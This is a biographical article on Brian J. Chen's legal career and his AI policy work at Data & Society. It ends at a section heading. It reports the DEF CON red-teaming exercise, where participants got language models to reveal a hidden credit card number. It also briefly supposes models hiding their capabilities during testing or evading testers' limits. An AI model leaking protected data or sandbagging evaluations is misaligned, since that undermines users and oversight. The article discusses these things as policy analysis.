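# The career and AI policy work of Brian J. Chen of Data &amp; Society

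## Education, police reform and labor law before 2023

Brian J. Chen is an American lawyer who became policy director of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, in February 2023. He came to technology policy from police reform and labor law, and most of the earlier writing credited to him is about drivers and couriers who find work through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. His Data & Society biography lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Michigan and a law degree from New York University, both without dates.

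Data & Society is an independent nonprofit that studies the social effects of data, automation and AI. The researcher danah boyd founded it, and Janet Haven was executive director when Chen arrived. Its staff take what they call a sociotechnical approach, explaining what a technology does by looking at the people, institutions and power around it as well as the technology itself. *Discriminating Tastes*, a 2016 study for the institute by Alex Rosenblat and colleagues, examined how racial bias can enter the star ratings that passengers give Uber drivers. A policy team takes findings like these to government, advocacy groups and companies.

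### Police reform in Cleveland

The earlier of the two jobs in Chen's official biographies was at the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school. The center lists him as a former senior program manager but gives no dates. He had evidently left by June 2021, when he was signing articles as a staff attorney elsewhere.

Calls for police accountability usually concern misconduct investigations, prosecutions and court review. The Policing Project (2024) calls this back-end accountability because it starts only after something has gone wrong. Its staff concentrate on the front end, where the public helps set the rules officers will follow.

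Chen did this kind of work in Cleveland, Ohio, under a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. In policing, a consent decree typically requires a city to reform its department while a monitor reports on its progress to a judge. The federal investigation behind Cleveland's decree began in March 2013, months after 13 officers fired 137 bullets and killed Malissa Williams and Timothy Russell. According to Signal Cleveland, investigators found that police often used more force than they needed against vulnerable residents. Judge Solomon Oliver Jr. signed the decree on June 12, 2015, according to the ACLU of Ohio. It has more than 400 paragraphs, and the summary in the City of Cleveland's *Consent Decree* groups the problems into eight areas, including use of force, crisis intervention and bias-free policing.

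A monitoring team started work that October. It drew up a first-year plan with the city and the Justice Department, and the court approved the plan in February 2016, as the Cleveland Police Monitoring Team reported. The monitors oversee the city's efforts day to day on the judge's behalf and report publicly twice a year. The terms quoted in the City of Cleveland's *Monitoring Team* also require them to assess whether the changes are producing constitutional and effective policing, professional treatment of individuals and greater public trust.

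Chen was a member of this team. When Data & Society (2023) announced his appointment, it credited him with leading efforts to give residents a say in new policies on use of force, community policing, and search and seizure, three of the decree's eight areas. How he did this is harder to establish. Two documents in the Policing Project's *Police-Community Engagement* collection concern Cleveland, a framework for community policing and the city's 2019 plan, but the listing names no author for either. Data & Society also did not say whom he consulted or what the residents changed.

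The decree was meant to last five years. After ten, Axios' *Cleveland consent decree under the microscope 10 years later* (2025) reported slow but steady progress on the reforms, and Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, was asking the Justice Department to consider dropping the case so that politicians would stop "holding [the police] back". By 2026 the city also wanted to end the decree, but the judge ruled that partial compliance was not enough, a decision that the law professor Jonathan Entin discussed in Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Jonathan Entin weighs in on Cleveland's consent decree and police reform* (2026). Another professor there, Ayesha Bell Hardaway, saw progress by the police but major gaps in oversight, accountability and community trust. None of this measures Chen's own contribution, since he held one job on a team that has had four monitors since 2015.

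Chen also led programs on community oversight of how police adopt and use technology, according to an earlier biography, Data & Society's *Brian Chen*. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory, lists questions that the Policing Project asks about such tools, including whether the agency has been open about a tool and whether anyone consulted the community before the police adopted it. These questions apply the front-end idea to equipment. Of Chen's police work, these programs are the closest to his present job. The biography names no city, product or report from them.

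### App-based workers

Chen then joined the National Employment Law Project, a nonprofit legal organization that has worked on behalf of underpaid and unemployed people for more than 50 years. He rose from staff attorney to senior staff attorney and led campaigns on app-based workers, who get paid tasks such as rides or deliveries through a company's digital platform.

Their main legal problem is classification. American labor law gives most of its protections to employees and treats independent contractors as running their own businesses. Contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance or workers' compensation. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, they also generally lack the protection of anti-discrimination, safety and collective bargaining laws. A company therefore spends much less on a driver who is a contractor than on an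 employee making the same trips. Chen put the saving at up to 30 percent of labor costs.

Much therefore depends on the test a state uses to tell employees from independent contractors. In 2018 the California Supreme Court adopted the "ABC test" for wage claims, and in 2019 the legislature wrote it into law and widened its reach with Assembly Bill 5. Under this test, a worker is an employee by default. The Economic Policy Institute counts eighteen states and the District of Columbia that use it for unemployment insurance, wage and hour rules, or both.

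In a Bloomberg Law article on June 2, 2021, Chen criticized the companies' answer to such laws, a draft New York bill called the "Right to Bargain Act" that Uber and Lyft had helped to broker. Workplace Fairness, a workers' rights site, reprinted the article. The bill would have let certain unions represent all the drivers or couriers in an industry once 10 percent of active workers had certified them. The unions would then negotiate with the companies at an industry council. If a majority of voting workers approved the terms, a state board would accept or modify them and apply them across the industry.

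Chen granted that bargaining for a whole industry can raise standards, but he objected that this bill shut out some groups that drivers had organized themselves, banned strikes and gave ordinary members no way to take part during the negotiations. His larger complaint was that, in exchange, workers would lose their rights under state and local labor law, even if a court found them to be employees, and cities could no longer set better terms. The bill would also end New York City's minimum pay rules for ride-hail drivers, so they would begin bargaining from about half their current pay.

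He placed the bill in the history of a national push Uber began in 2014 for state laws classifying drivers as contractors. Bills of this kind passed in more than forty states by 2017. Once workers started winning in courts and legislatures, Chen argued, the companies changed tactics and offered a "third way" between contractor and employee, with a few new benefits in exchange for a permanent exemption from the rest. The openly partisan article urges legislators to reject any proposal that has had input from Uber, Lyft or DoorDash, whatever its contents, and dismisses the companies' main argument, flexibility, as sleight of hand.

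The New York plan failed within days. The news site Vice reported on June 9 that it was dead, and the National Employment Law Project later credited a coalition of workers' rights groups with defeating it. No evidence shows how much Chen's article contributed.

Chen made the same argument to Congress. In the National Employment Law Project's *78 Groups Urge Congress to Extend Labor Protections*, he warned that a federal third category would encourage every industry to move its jobs onto apps. He said some employers in health care, retail and hospitality had already begun to manage staff this way or to use outside agencies. The rest of his warning was a forecast, and whether it comes true depends on how much of the economy companies can profitably split into separate tasks. Parrott and Moe (2022) also thank Chen for comments in their New School study of independent contractors in New York.

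### The brief against Proposition 22

In California, the companies had already won an exemption from Assembly Bill 5 for app-based drivers. They spent $224 million on the campaign for Proposition 22, which voters passed in November 2020 by 58.6 to 41.4 percent. The California Court of Appeal described the measure's terms in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2023). A driver is a contractor so long as the company does not dictate hours, require the driver to accept particular jobs, or forbid work for competitors (except during a job) or in other lawful occupations. In return, the companies must provide a minimum earnings guarantee, accident insurance and, for those who drive enough, a health care subsidy. The legislature can amend the measure only by a seven-eighths vote in both houses.

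Several drivers and the Service Employees International Union sued, and in August 2021 a trial judge struck down the whole measure. Chen and his colleague Laura Padin welcomed the ruling in the National Employment Law Project's *Prop 22 Was a Failure for California’s App-Based Workers*. The page now lists only Padin as author, but the National Employment Law Project (2022) credited both and dated the post to September 16, 2021. The companies' coalition saw the ruling as an insult to voters, and its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, told Courthouse News that it would appeal at once.

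On appeal, Chen was one of four lawyers on an amicus brief, a submission from people outside a case who want to inform the court. They represented four driver groups and more than twenty legal and policy organizations. The National Employment Law Project's *Application for Leave to File Proposed Brief and Proposed Brief* (2022) is dated May 23 and was signed by Hina Shah of Golden Gate University. Chen was not licensed in California, according to a note beside his name, and the document does not show which passages he wrote.

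The lawyers claimed that Proposition 22 had replaced rights that drivers already held with something worse. They first cited surveys to show that driving was not a side job. Almost half of the drivers in a Los Angeles survey worked at least 35 hours a week. In San Francisco, ride-hail drivers took in about $900 a week on average. After expenses, that average fell to as little as $360, and perhaps one in five drivers earned nothing.

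The central dispute was about pay. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich, of the University of California, Berkeley, had calculated that the measure guaranteed only $5.64 an hour. A study funded by Lyft put the figure at $25 to $27. Much of the difference comes from how the estimates treat waiting time and car expenses. The guarantee is 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for "engaged time", when the driver is on a job. With a minimum wage of $13, that makes $15.60 for an engaged hour. By the industry's estimates, drivers spend up to 37 percent of their time on the app without a passenger, which would reduce the guarantee to about $9.80 for each hour logged in, before mileage payments and the cost of running the car. The lawyers said the Lyft study had miscounted both waiting time and expenses. The Berkeley and Lyft estimates both predate the vote, so neither measures what drivers earned afterward.

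The brief also criticized the benefits. Almost 86 percent of drivers in one poll would not have qualified for the health subsidy. The new accident insurance could stop disability payments after 104 weeks, whereas workers' compensation can pay for life. The lawyers cited *Discriminating Tastes*, from Chen's future employer Data & Society, for the point that customer ratings probably carry racial bias. They acknowledged that no study had yet measured how often riders turn drivers down because of race or sex.

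The companies' best argument was flexibility. They told the court that drivers have "unprecedented autonomy" and can decide not to work this week or this month, and in Uber-funded surveys, 79 percent of drivers had said they preferred to be contractors. The lawyers replied that only 10 percent of drivers had answered, and that the questions made them choose between benefits and flexible hours, as if no job could offer both. California courts had held since 1943 that workers who choose their own hours can still be employees. The lawyers added that Uber had let drivers see destinations and set minimum fares before the vote, then withdrawn both options a few months afterwards because too many drivers were declining rides.

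This answers the legal point better than the practical one. The law allows an employer to let workers choose their hours but does not require it, and a company that owed wages for waiting time would have good reason to limit how many drivers could log in. The lawyers had a survey in which most drivers said they would give up flexibility for regular schedules and guaranteed benefits, but one of its two publishers was a branch of the union that had brought the lawsuit.

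In March 2023, after Chen had left, the appeal court upheld nearly all of Proposition 22 and struck out only parts of the section on amendments. The judges said they do not weigh the economic or social wisdom of a ballot measure, which made most of the brief's evidence irrelevant. The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld contractor status on July 25, 2024. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) explains that the court found no conflict with the legislature's power over workers' compensation. Business groups welcomed the decision, and CalChamber's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22* (2024) said it kept flexible work open to thousands. Instacart shopper Stephanie Whitfield, who had joined a brief on the companies' side, called it "a huge sigh of relief" in Protect App-Based Drivers & Services' *California Supreme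 Court Unanimously Upholds Proposition 22 in Historic Ruling* (2024).

### Appointment at Data & Society

Data & Society announced on February 22, 2023, that Chen would lead its policy engagement team, focusing on algorithmic accountability and preventing harm from technology. He was to make the institute's research better known to civil society groups, government and the technology industry, and to use it to push for policy change. Chen said he hoped to continue "elevating empirical research with decision-makers" so that communities would be free from "algorithmic and digitalized harms".

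The institute described his background as "movement lawyering". Lawyers use the term for legal work that supports organized groups of affected people, in which the group sets the goals and a lawsuit is one tool among several. The Proposition 22 brief fits the description because its client list begins with driver groups, and Chen wrote in the Bloomberg Law article that workers themselves must lead. The announcement also mentions testimony at hearings and amicus briefs in state and federal courts, including the US Supreme Court, but identifies none of them.

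Chen was Data & Society's second policy director. The first, Brittany Smith, started on February 1, 2021, with almost the same duties, as Data & Society (2021) described them. Smith had spent ten years at Google's parent company, Alphabet, most recently at its AI laboratory, DeepMind, where she ran outreach to partners and the public on racial justice, human rights and AI policy. Chen, by contrast, had spent his last job campaigning against technology companies. He joined Serena Oduro, a senior policy analyst already on the team.

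## Federal AI policy and the sociotechnical approach, 2023 and 2024

Within five months of his appointment, Chen signed two long filings to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for public comment on AI. The office had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting people from harmful automated systems, in October 2022. Chen and his colleagues wanted the government to turn those principles into rules.

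### Filings on workers and national priorities

The first filing, Data & Society's *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request* (2023), dealt with automated surveillance and management at work. Chen signed it on June 21 with four of the institute's researchers. They began by separating two practices that the White House had treated as one: surveillance, which is collecting data on workers, and algorithmic management, which is using software to schedule, direct, pay or discipline them. Algorithmic management can run on data about the weather or customer traffic, so a law that only stopped employers from collecting workers' personal data would leave much of it in place.

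Parts of the filing continue Chen's work on app-based workers. Chen and his colleagues pointed out that even if drivers won employee status, companies such as Uber could still refuse to pay them for time spent waiting for a job. They asked the Labor Department to say whether waiting on an app counts as paid time. They also wanted labor regulators to presume that a company using such software controls its workers, and discrimination regulators to look at employers who rely on customers to assess workers. Amazon's Flex delivery drivers, for instance, can lose work over poor customer reviews.

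Agencies already had the power to act on most of these requests without waiting for Congress. Much of the evidence came from the institute's own interviews with workers, which are more useful for explaining how a system causes harm than for measuring how often it does.

Chen signed the second filing, Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023), on July 7 with Serena Oduro and Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College and senior policy fellow at the institute. Friedler had helped write the Blueprint while working at the White House. The three asked the White House to apply the Blueprint across federal agencies, steer AI development toward public goals, ban the most harmful uses, limit job losses and improve the jobs AI creates, pay for research and education, and work with Congress on legislation.

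They wanted more than voluntary safeguards because they distinguished risks from harms. A risk is a probability, such as the chance that a system wrongly denies someone a benefit, and careful engineering can lower it. They argued that other harms are certain however careful the engineers are, such as the energy that large models use and the low pay of the people who label data. They called these harms "intrinsic to the technology itself". That overstates the case, at least for pay, because a company can raise wages without changing its model, and they demanded higher wages in the same filing. They also asked for these to be American jobs, which would take work away from the low-paid workers overseas whose conditions they criticized.

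The three wanted the government to begin with a public goal, such as preventing cancer deaths, and support AI only where it could plausibly help. They proposed banning police software that supposedly detects emotions, and constant monitoring as a condition of getting housing, work or schooling. They also wanted a fuller public inventory of the government's AI. The Justice Department had left out a tool for assessing prisoners' risk, although its own research agency had reported racial bias in it.

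### What red-teaming can establish

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. In August 2023, with White House backing, visitors to the DEF CON security conference red-teamed eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf wrote about the event that month in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (2023). In October, Friedler and Chen joined them for a policy brief. Because the other three started on the subject earlier, the research in the brief is probably more theirs than Chen's.

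Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) reported in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that more than 2,200 people took part, working through 21 set challenges in 50-minute sessions. A challenge to extract a hidden credit card number drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which over a thousand succeeded. Judges accepted about half of the submissions across all the challenges.

Red-teaming works well for problems like the credit card challenge, where everyone can agree on whether the model revealed the number. It works less well for fairness, because people disagree about what fairness means and so will disagree about whether a given answer is unfair. A red team can also judge a system only by the tests it runs. At DEF CON, the organizers had fixed the challenges in advance, which ruled out finding failures that nobody had thought of, and some participants said the exercise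 was not really red-teaming for that reason.

The five authors therefore recommended combining red-teaming with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation. They said developers should give outsiders full access, state what a test cannot assess and, before testing begins, have staff and money ready to fix problems.

Other researchers agree about the limits of red-teaming. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, makes the same point that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The case for the alternatives is weaker, since Friedler and colleagues reported no comparison in which an impact assessment or a consultation caught a harm that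 red-teaming had missed. Data & Society later published a longer report on the subject without Chen, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025).

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Two days later, the Office of Management and Budget published a draft memo on federal agencies' own use of AI. In *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*, Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023) praised the memo much more than the order. Friedler was not a neutral judge of the memo, since she contributed to it during her time in the White House, according to her biographical note in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025).

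The draft memo listed types of AI that agencies should presume to affect people's safety or rights, such as hiring algorithms and criminal risk assessments. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its purpose and expected benefit, the risks to different groups, and the quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use it. While using the system, the agency had to keep checking it for bias, consult the people it affected and offer a human alternative. An agency that did not follow these practices had to stop using the system. Friedler and colleagues liked the list because it spared agencies from starting each risk assessment from scratch. They also expected it to influence private companies, because the rules covered AI that agencies bought as well as AI they built.

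They were less happy with the order's treatment of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other media. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry for national defense, so companies had to test and report only on dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. The order selected models by size, using thresholds that seemed to come straight from a policy paper by OpenAI and others, with little justification. It also named red-teaming as the only test. They listed other gaps too, including the lack of a ban on harmful practices or conditions on federal grants to cities and states. Chen, Friedler and Oduro had asked for both in July.

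Friedler and Chen followed up on December 5 with Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments on OMB’s Advancing Governance, Innovation* (2023), which welcomed the draft memo as an important step. The Brookings commentary had warned that a later president could undo the order. President Trump did so at the start of his second term, and then replaced the memo with guidance that Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* described as similar.

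### The explainer with Jacob Metcalf

Jacob Metcalf, Chen's main co-author on the ideas behind this work, has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of California, Santa Cruz. In 2023 he directed AI on the Ground, the institute's research program on the social effects of algorithmic systems. He studies how institutions hold AI developers to account, and especially how affected communities can influence how others measure and document harm. One of his projects examined a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring algorithms. He is now an affiliate of the institute and runs operations at Eloso Intelligence, a company he founded, according to Data & Society's *Jacob Metcalf*.

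*A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, which Chen and Metcalf published in May 2024, explains the term "sociotechnical", which governments and AI companies had begun to use loosely. The term comes from a study of a British coal mine after the Second World War. The mine's owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output, but unhappy miners slowed down and the gains disappeared. The owner hired researchers from the Tavistock Institute, who interviewed the men. Previously, small, stable teams had each worked their own tunnel for pay based on the weight of coal they dug, so they took pride in their work and competed with other teams. The new machines needed many men at once, which broke up the teams and hid what each man contributed. The researchers concluded that the owner had to fix the machinery and the organization of work together, and they called the combination a "socio-technical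 system".

Chen and Metcalf argue that neither the technical nor the social part can explain a result without the other, which goes further than saying that technology affects society. They describe the sociotechnical approach as a method of observation and reject the use of "sociotechnical" as a synonym for "ethical" or "woke".

They also conclude that developers, the organizations that use AI, and regulators should all answer for what happens after release. That conclusion needs a further argument, since knowing that a hospital's use of a tool caused it to fail does not settle how to divide the blame between the hospital and the vendor.

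The explainer offers policymakers three questions, each illustrated with a case. For "What are the systems around the technology?", the case is SepsisWatch, a tool that helps staff at Duke University Hospital detect sepsis, a condition that is often deadly and hard to diagnose. Its designers had planned around doctors, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of running the program and interpreting its results, and they had to find new ways of working with the doctors. The tool worked, and researchers credited much of its success to this unplanned labor.

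The case illustrating the question "What is the problem this technology can actually solve?" is closest to Chen's earlier career. In 2016 Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to use an app called Electronic Visit Verification. It tracks their location and has them log each activity. Lawmakers wanted to reduce fraud and waste, and vendors promised that aides would spend less time idle. The law required the system to be "minimally burdensome", but federal officials gave the states little guidance, and some states chose intrusive designs.

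The app was designed for care that consists of separate tasks at a known place and time, and much of an aide's work does not fit that description. Aides had to log activities as they happened or stay inside a GPS zone, which interfered with care, and they could be paid late or lose wages over small mistakes. They told the institute in interviews that they felt like suspects. The 2023 filing on worker surveillance had already used this case and said that the app was causing aides to leave an industry short of workers.

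Chen and Metcalf then say that lawmakers could have studied how aides worked before choosing a tool, asked patients what care they needed, and considered what an accusation of fraud means in a low-wage workforce made up mostly of women of color. Lawmakers could also have asked whether tracking was the right response at all, given how badly the country provides for home care. The explainer's weak point is its claim that the app had "the opposite effect" of improving care. That claim rests largely on a 2021 study by Alexandra Mateescu for the institute, and the explainer gives no figures for the fraud prevented or the care lost. Without those figures, a legislator who cares most about fraud could believe every interview and still keep the app.

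Data labeling in Kenya illustrates the question "What power inequalities are at play?" OpenAI needed examples of toxic language to train a filter that would stop its GPT-3 model from producing it, so it hired an outsourcing firm whose low-paid Kenyan workers read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and racist speech. The filter protected users from this material by exposing the workers to it. This is a strong argument for better pay and conditions, but not against building filters.

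In a companion one-pager, Chen and Metcalf, in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, attached three recommendations to each question.

| Question | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| What are the systems around the technology? | Add continuing evaluation in real use to technical audits; fund research on AI's economic, environmental, social and political effects; hire scholars who study social dynamics |
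| What is the problem this technology can actually solve? | Stop using AI that does not demonstrably work in practice; ban it where the stakes are too high whatever its accuracy, as in public benefits decisions or criminal justice; guarantee human recourse or appeal when a system fails |
| What power inequalities are at play? | Give workers more say over workplace technology; limit data collection and ban the riskiest kinds, such as mass biometric surveillance; require transparent and explainable systems |

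### Chen on AI safety as a field

The explainer lists "the risk of catastrophic injury to humanity" among AI's possible harms, along with harm to workers, marginalized groups and the environment. Chen and Metcalf say that technical work such as correcting training data and finding vulnerabilities is necessary for safe AI but too narrow, because it suggests that responsibility ends with the software. They also criticize the "outsize influence" of technologists with the money to steer safety policy.

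Chen had made this last point more sharply on his own six months earlier, in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023). He took up a suggestion from Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues that AI safety is better understood as a community than as a concept. He described a well-funded group that warns that machines may exterminate humanity. The group includes believers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He contrasted this group with advocates who work on present harms to workers, civil rights and the climate. Politicians were bringing both groups together under the word “safety”, and Chen feared that the second group would lose out as a result.

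Chen supported his argument with a historical analogy. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa has argued that the Truman administration, trying to protect Black Americans from white mobs, promised freedom from "lawless violence". In her account, this made lawful police violence look acceptable, and reformers improved police procedure instead of challenging the violence itself. Chen granted that "of course, AI should be safe", but thought AI policy could follow the same pattern, with activists left to enforce audits and reports while companies kept collecting data and weakening workers' position.

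The analogy shows that such a thing can happen, but not that audits prevent stronger measures. Chen's Brookings commentary appeared a day after the essay and welcomed a memo with many assessment and reporting requirements. The two positions are compatible if the procedures can lead to a decision to stop using a system, as they could under the memo, and the essay would have been more useful if it had included this point.

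It also does not examine the danger itself. A group's funding and its members' beliefs do not show whether the group is right about the risk. The Brookings commentary calls the idea that AI will end humanity "overblown" without giving a reason.

The two camps are also less separate than Chen described. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk given that December, Krueger (2023), a researcher concerned with human extinction, told other safety researchers that theirs was not a purely technical problem, since safety is expensive and companies have too little incentive to pay for it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which asks what the field should cover, includes research on bias, misinformation and privacy. If "AI safety" covers all of this, much of the dispute is about priorities and money.

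### The Senate roadmap

In May 2024, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer released a roadmap for AI legislation. Civil rights groups complained that it offered them little. In *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, Chen (2024) argued that this was due not only to lobbying and the need for compromise, but also to the senators seeing AI mainly as an engineering breakthrough to protect.

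The senators had proposed judging a system's risk by its capabilities, using measures such as the amount of computation behind it, and then testing it with red-teaming, audits and similar methods. Chen found "nothing objectionable" in this list but thought it incomplete, because ordinary software can do as much harm as the most advanced model if an employer or agency uses it badly. He noticed the same gap in health care, which the senators wanted AI to improve while paying little attention to the workers who would have to make it work, as the nurses had at Duke.

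He also criticized the senators for assuming that AI would replace workers and for offering mainly retraining in response. He wrote that lawmakers should improve conditions for people already working under surveillance and algorithmic management instead of "tilting at the windmills of automation". This was a change of emphasis from July 2023, when he signed a filing that said AI "stands to displace many workers" and asked the government to limit job losses. Poor working conditions now do not make later job losses less likely, and a legislature can address both.

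### Using the approach before and after release

Chen and Metcalf say their three questions are a starting point, not a full toolkit. A legislature could adopt some of the recommendations almost unchanged, such as keeping AI out of decisions on public benefits. Others would still require a regulator to make the hardest decisions, about how much evidence shows that a system works and which stakes are too high. The cases also rely on hindsight. It is fairly easy to see which facts about home care mattered once an app has failed, but a regulator in 2016 would have had to identify them in advance, although asking some aides would have been an easy first step.

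*AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a second brief from the same month, is more practical. In it, Oduro and Kneese advised federal agencies to hire social scientists without also requiring technical training, and to make vendors show that they had evaluated a system's social effects before selling it to the government. The 2023 draft memo went further. It listed systems, set out steps for agencies to follow, and specified when an agency must stop using one.

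Researchers are often told to "translate" their findings for policymakers, which fairly describes the explainer and much of Chen's job. In *Troubling translation*, which Chen did not co-write, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argued from two case studies that this advice overlooks how complicated policymaking is, and that meaningful relationships matter more. By their account, a good explainer will change little unless its authors also have working ties to the people who write the rules. Friedler, who came to the institute's policy work from the White House, provided one such tie.

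The sociotechnical approach has less to offer when something goes wrong inside a model before anyone outside the company uses it, such as when the model hides what it can do during testing or gets around limits its testers have set. Chen and Metcalf leave questions such as whether a system runs reliably in the laboratory to technical analysis, and call their method "particularly relevant to deployment". In a footnote they accept that a laboratory is a social setting too, but they keep the distinction between questions before and after deployment because they are writing about regulation. Under that division, finding such a fault is a job for engineers. Sociotechnical researchers could help explain why a company missed the fault or released the model anyway, by asking who ran the tests and who had the power to delay the release.

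This also weakens Chen's case against the Senate roadmap. Before a model is released, there are no patients, drivers or aides to observe, so a regulator deciding which models to examine has to rely on something like computation or measured capabilities. These are crude guides, and Chen is right that they miss harmful uses of simple software. But if a model could do serious damage during testing or in its first days of use, a real-world evaluation would come too late. Oduro and Kneese come closer to addressing this problem. They note that the most powerful models have no fixed set of uses or users, and cite a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers to keep capability tests and add studies of how people interact with a system and how it affects society.

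## Disputes over federal AI rules in 2025

After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump turned federal AI policy toward outperforming China with as little regulation as possible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). He also created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk. After two years of asking the White House for new rules, Chen spent much of 2025 defending existing rules and the agencies and states that enforced them.

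### AI and government efficiency

DOGE's staff wanted to use AI to shrink the government. In *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency*, a brief dated March 26, 2025, Chen disputed four claims behind this plan: that AI can do many federal employees' jobs, that it chooses objectively whom to fire and what to cut, that it can find waste and fraud, and that efficiency should be the government's top priority. Chen noted that the idea was already spreading. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, promised to use AI to "uncover hidden waste", and the British prime minister called it a "golden opportunity" to make government smaller.

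On jobs, Chen listed three failures: a New York City chatbot had told businesses to break the law, a Michigan system had wrongly flagged people for unemployment fraud, and in one study AI did worse than judges at predicting who would reoffend. He added that even improved AI would need experienced staff to fit it into an agency's work, as the sepsis tool at Duke had. The failures matter less as models improve, and models have improved a great deal since March 2025. The point about staff holds up better, but it shows only that agencies need some experienced people, not that they need as many as before.

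His main evidence on fraud came from Indiana, which signed a $1 billion contract to automate decisions about public assistance. The state canceled it after more than one million residents had lost or been refused food stamps, Medicaid or cash benefits, an increase of 54 percent over three years. Chen also argued that recipients commit little fraud. Less than 1 percent of food stamp benefits go to ineligible households, and health care providers commit most Medicaid fraud. The Medicaid point complicates his case because software could look for suspicious bills from providers without cutting off any patient, a use Chen did not discuss.

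Chen gave weaker support for his claims about DOGE's motives. He argued that whoever designs an AI system makes policy choices, such as what counts as good performance, and that DOGE was using AI for "a specific political project" of controlling public services and cutting help for the poor. But he cited nothing about how DOGE's tools worked. His only source on DOGE was an Atlantic article, which he used to criticize DOGE's cuts to research.

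Chen accepted that agencies can benefit from higher productivity. He objected to making efficiency the main goal because that had pushed aside aims such as equality, while tax breaks grew without the same restraint. In his view, a careful "scalpel" would therefore have the same flaws as Musk's "hacksaw". Evidence about AI cannot settle this disagreement, which is about the purpose of government.

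### Military spending on AI

In *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech*, published on June 9, 2025, Chen, the sociologist Tina M. Park and the journalist Alex Pasternack contrasted the cuts at civilian agencies with Trump's proposal for a $1 trillion defense budget. In fiscal year 2022, the Defense Department committed $415 billion, about half its budget, to contractors. Within six weeks of Trump's election victory, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon had announced partnerships with defense technology companies such as Palantir and Anduril.

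The three worried that civilians were helping to build military technology without knowing it. In 2012 Google experimented with putting street names and traffic signs into CAPTCHAs, the tests that check whether a visitor is human. Visitors' answers labeled images that could train computer vision, which has military uses. Companies could then sell war-tested tools to domestic police departments. The three also expected companies to gain influence over the government and protection from oversight as the military came to depend on them.

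The CAPTCHA example shows that people label data unknowingly, but not that any of those labels were used in a weapon. The three also did not name a rule that a company had escaped through its defense work. Later evidence is mixed. Liccardo (2026), in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, wrote that the Pentagon had purged Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency installed it on classified networks. The Pentagon could evidently drop a leading supplier, but another part of the same security establishment still wanted the model.

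### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides or blocks state law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the ban defined AI broadly and would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any rule on it, although people disagreed about its exact scope.

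The strongest argument for a moratorium on state AI laws was the cost of compliance. A company that sells one hiring tool nationwide could face fifty definitions of a biased result, each with its own audits and notices, and would have to recheck the tool whenever a state changed its law. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* added that data crosses state borders, so virtually all business involving AI is interstate commerce. Supporters also argued that existing laws on discrimination, child safety and housing already cover AI. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, warned a House committee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development and deprive Americans of its benefits.

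This argument has some historical support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies, it has usually done so to keep a national industry from fragmenting, stop outlier states from setting rules for everyone, or draw on federal expertise, especially in national security.

Chen and his colleague Serena Oduro replied on June 18, while the bill was still before Congress. In *There's No Reason to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025), they pointed to state efforts to prevent discrimination by software in government programs, regulate landlords' use of algorithms to set rents, and deal with AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented. Supporters said the ban would help innovation, but Chen and Oduro said it would hold innovation back. One possible reason, suggested in Lawfare, is that rules that push companies to make AI safer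 may also make the public more willing to use it.

Chen and Oduro also said the ban would weaken protections for workers and consumers and concentrate the technology industry's market power. The claim about market power is the most doubtful, because start-ups often cannot afford lawyers in fifty states as large companies can, so differing state laws may also protect the biggest firms. Their case on protections is stronger, because the cost of following fifty sets of rules is a reason to have one national standard, and the House had not written one. Chen had raised a similar objection in 2021 to the New York bill on app-based workers, which would have stopped cities from setting better terms.

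The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Reason (2025) gives much of the credit to Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

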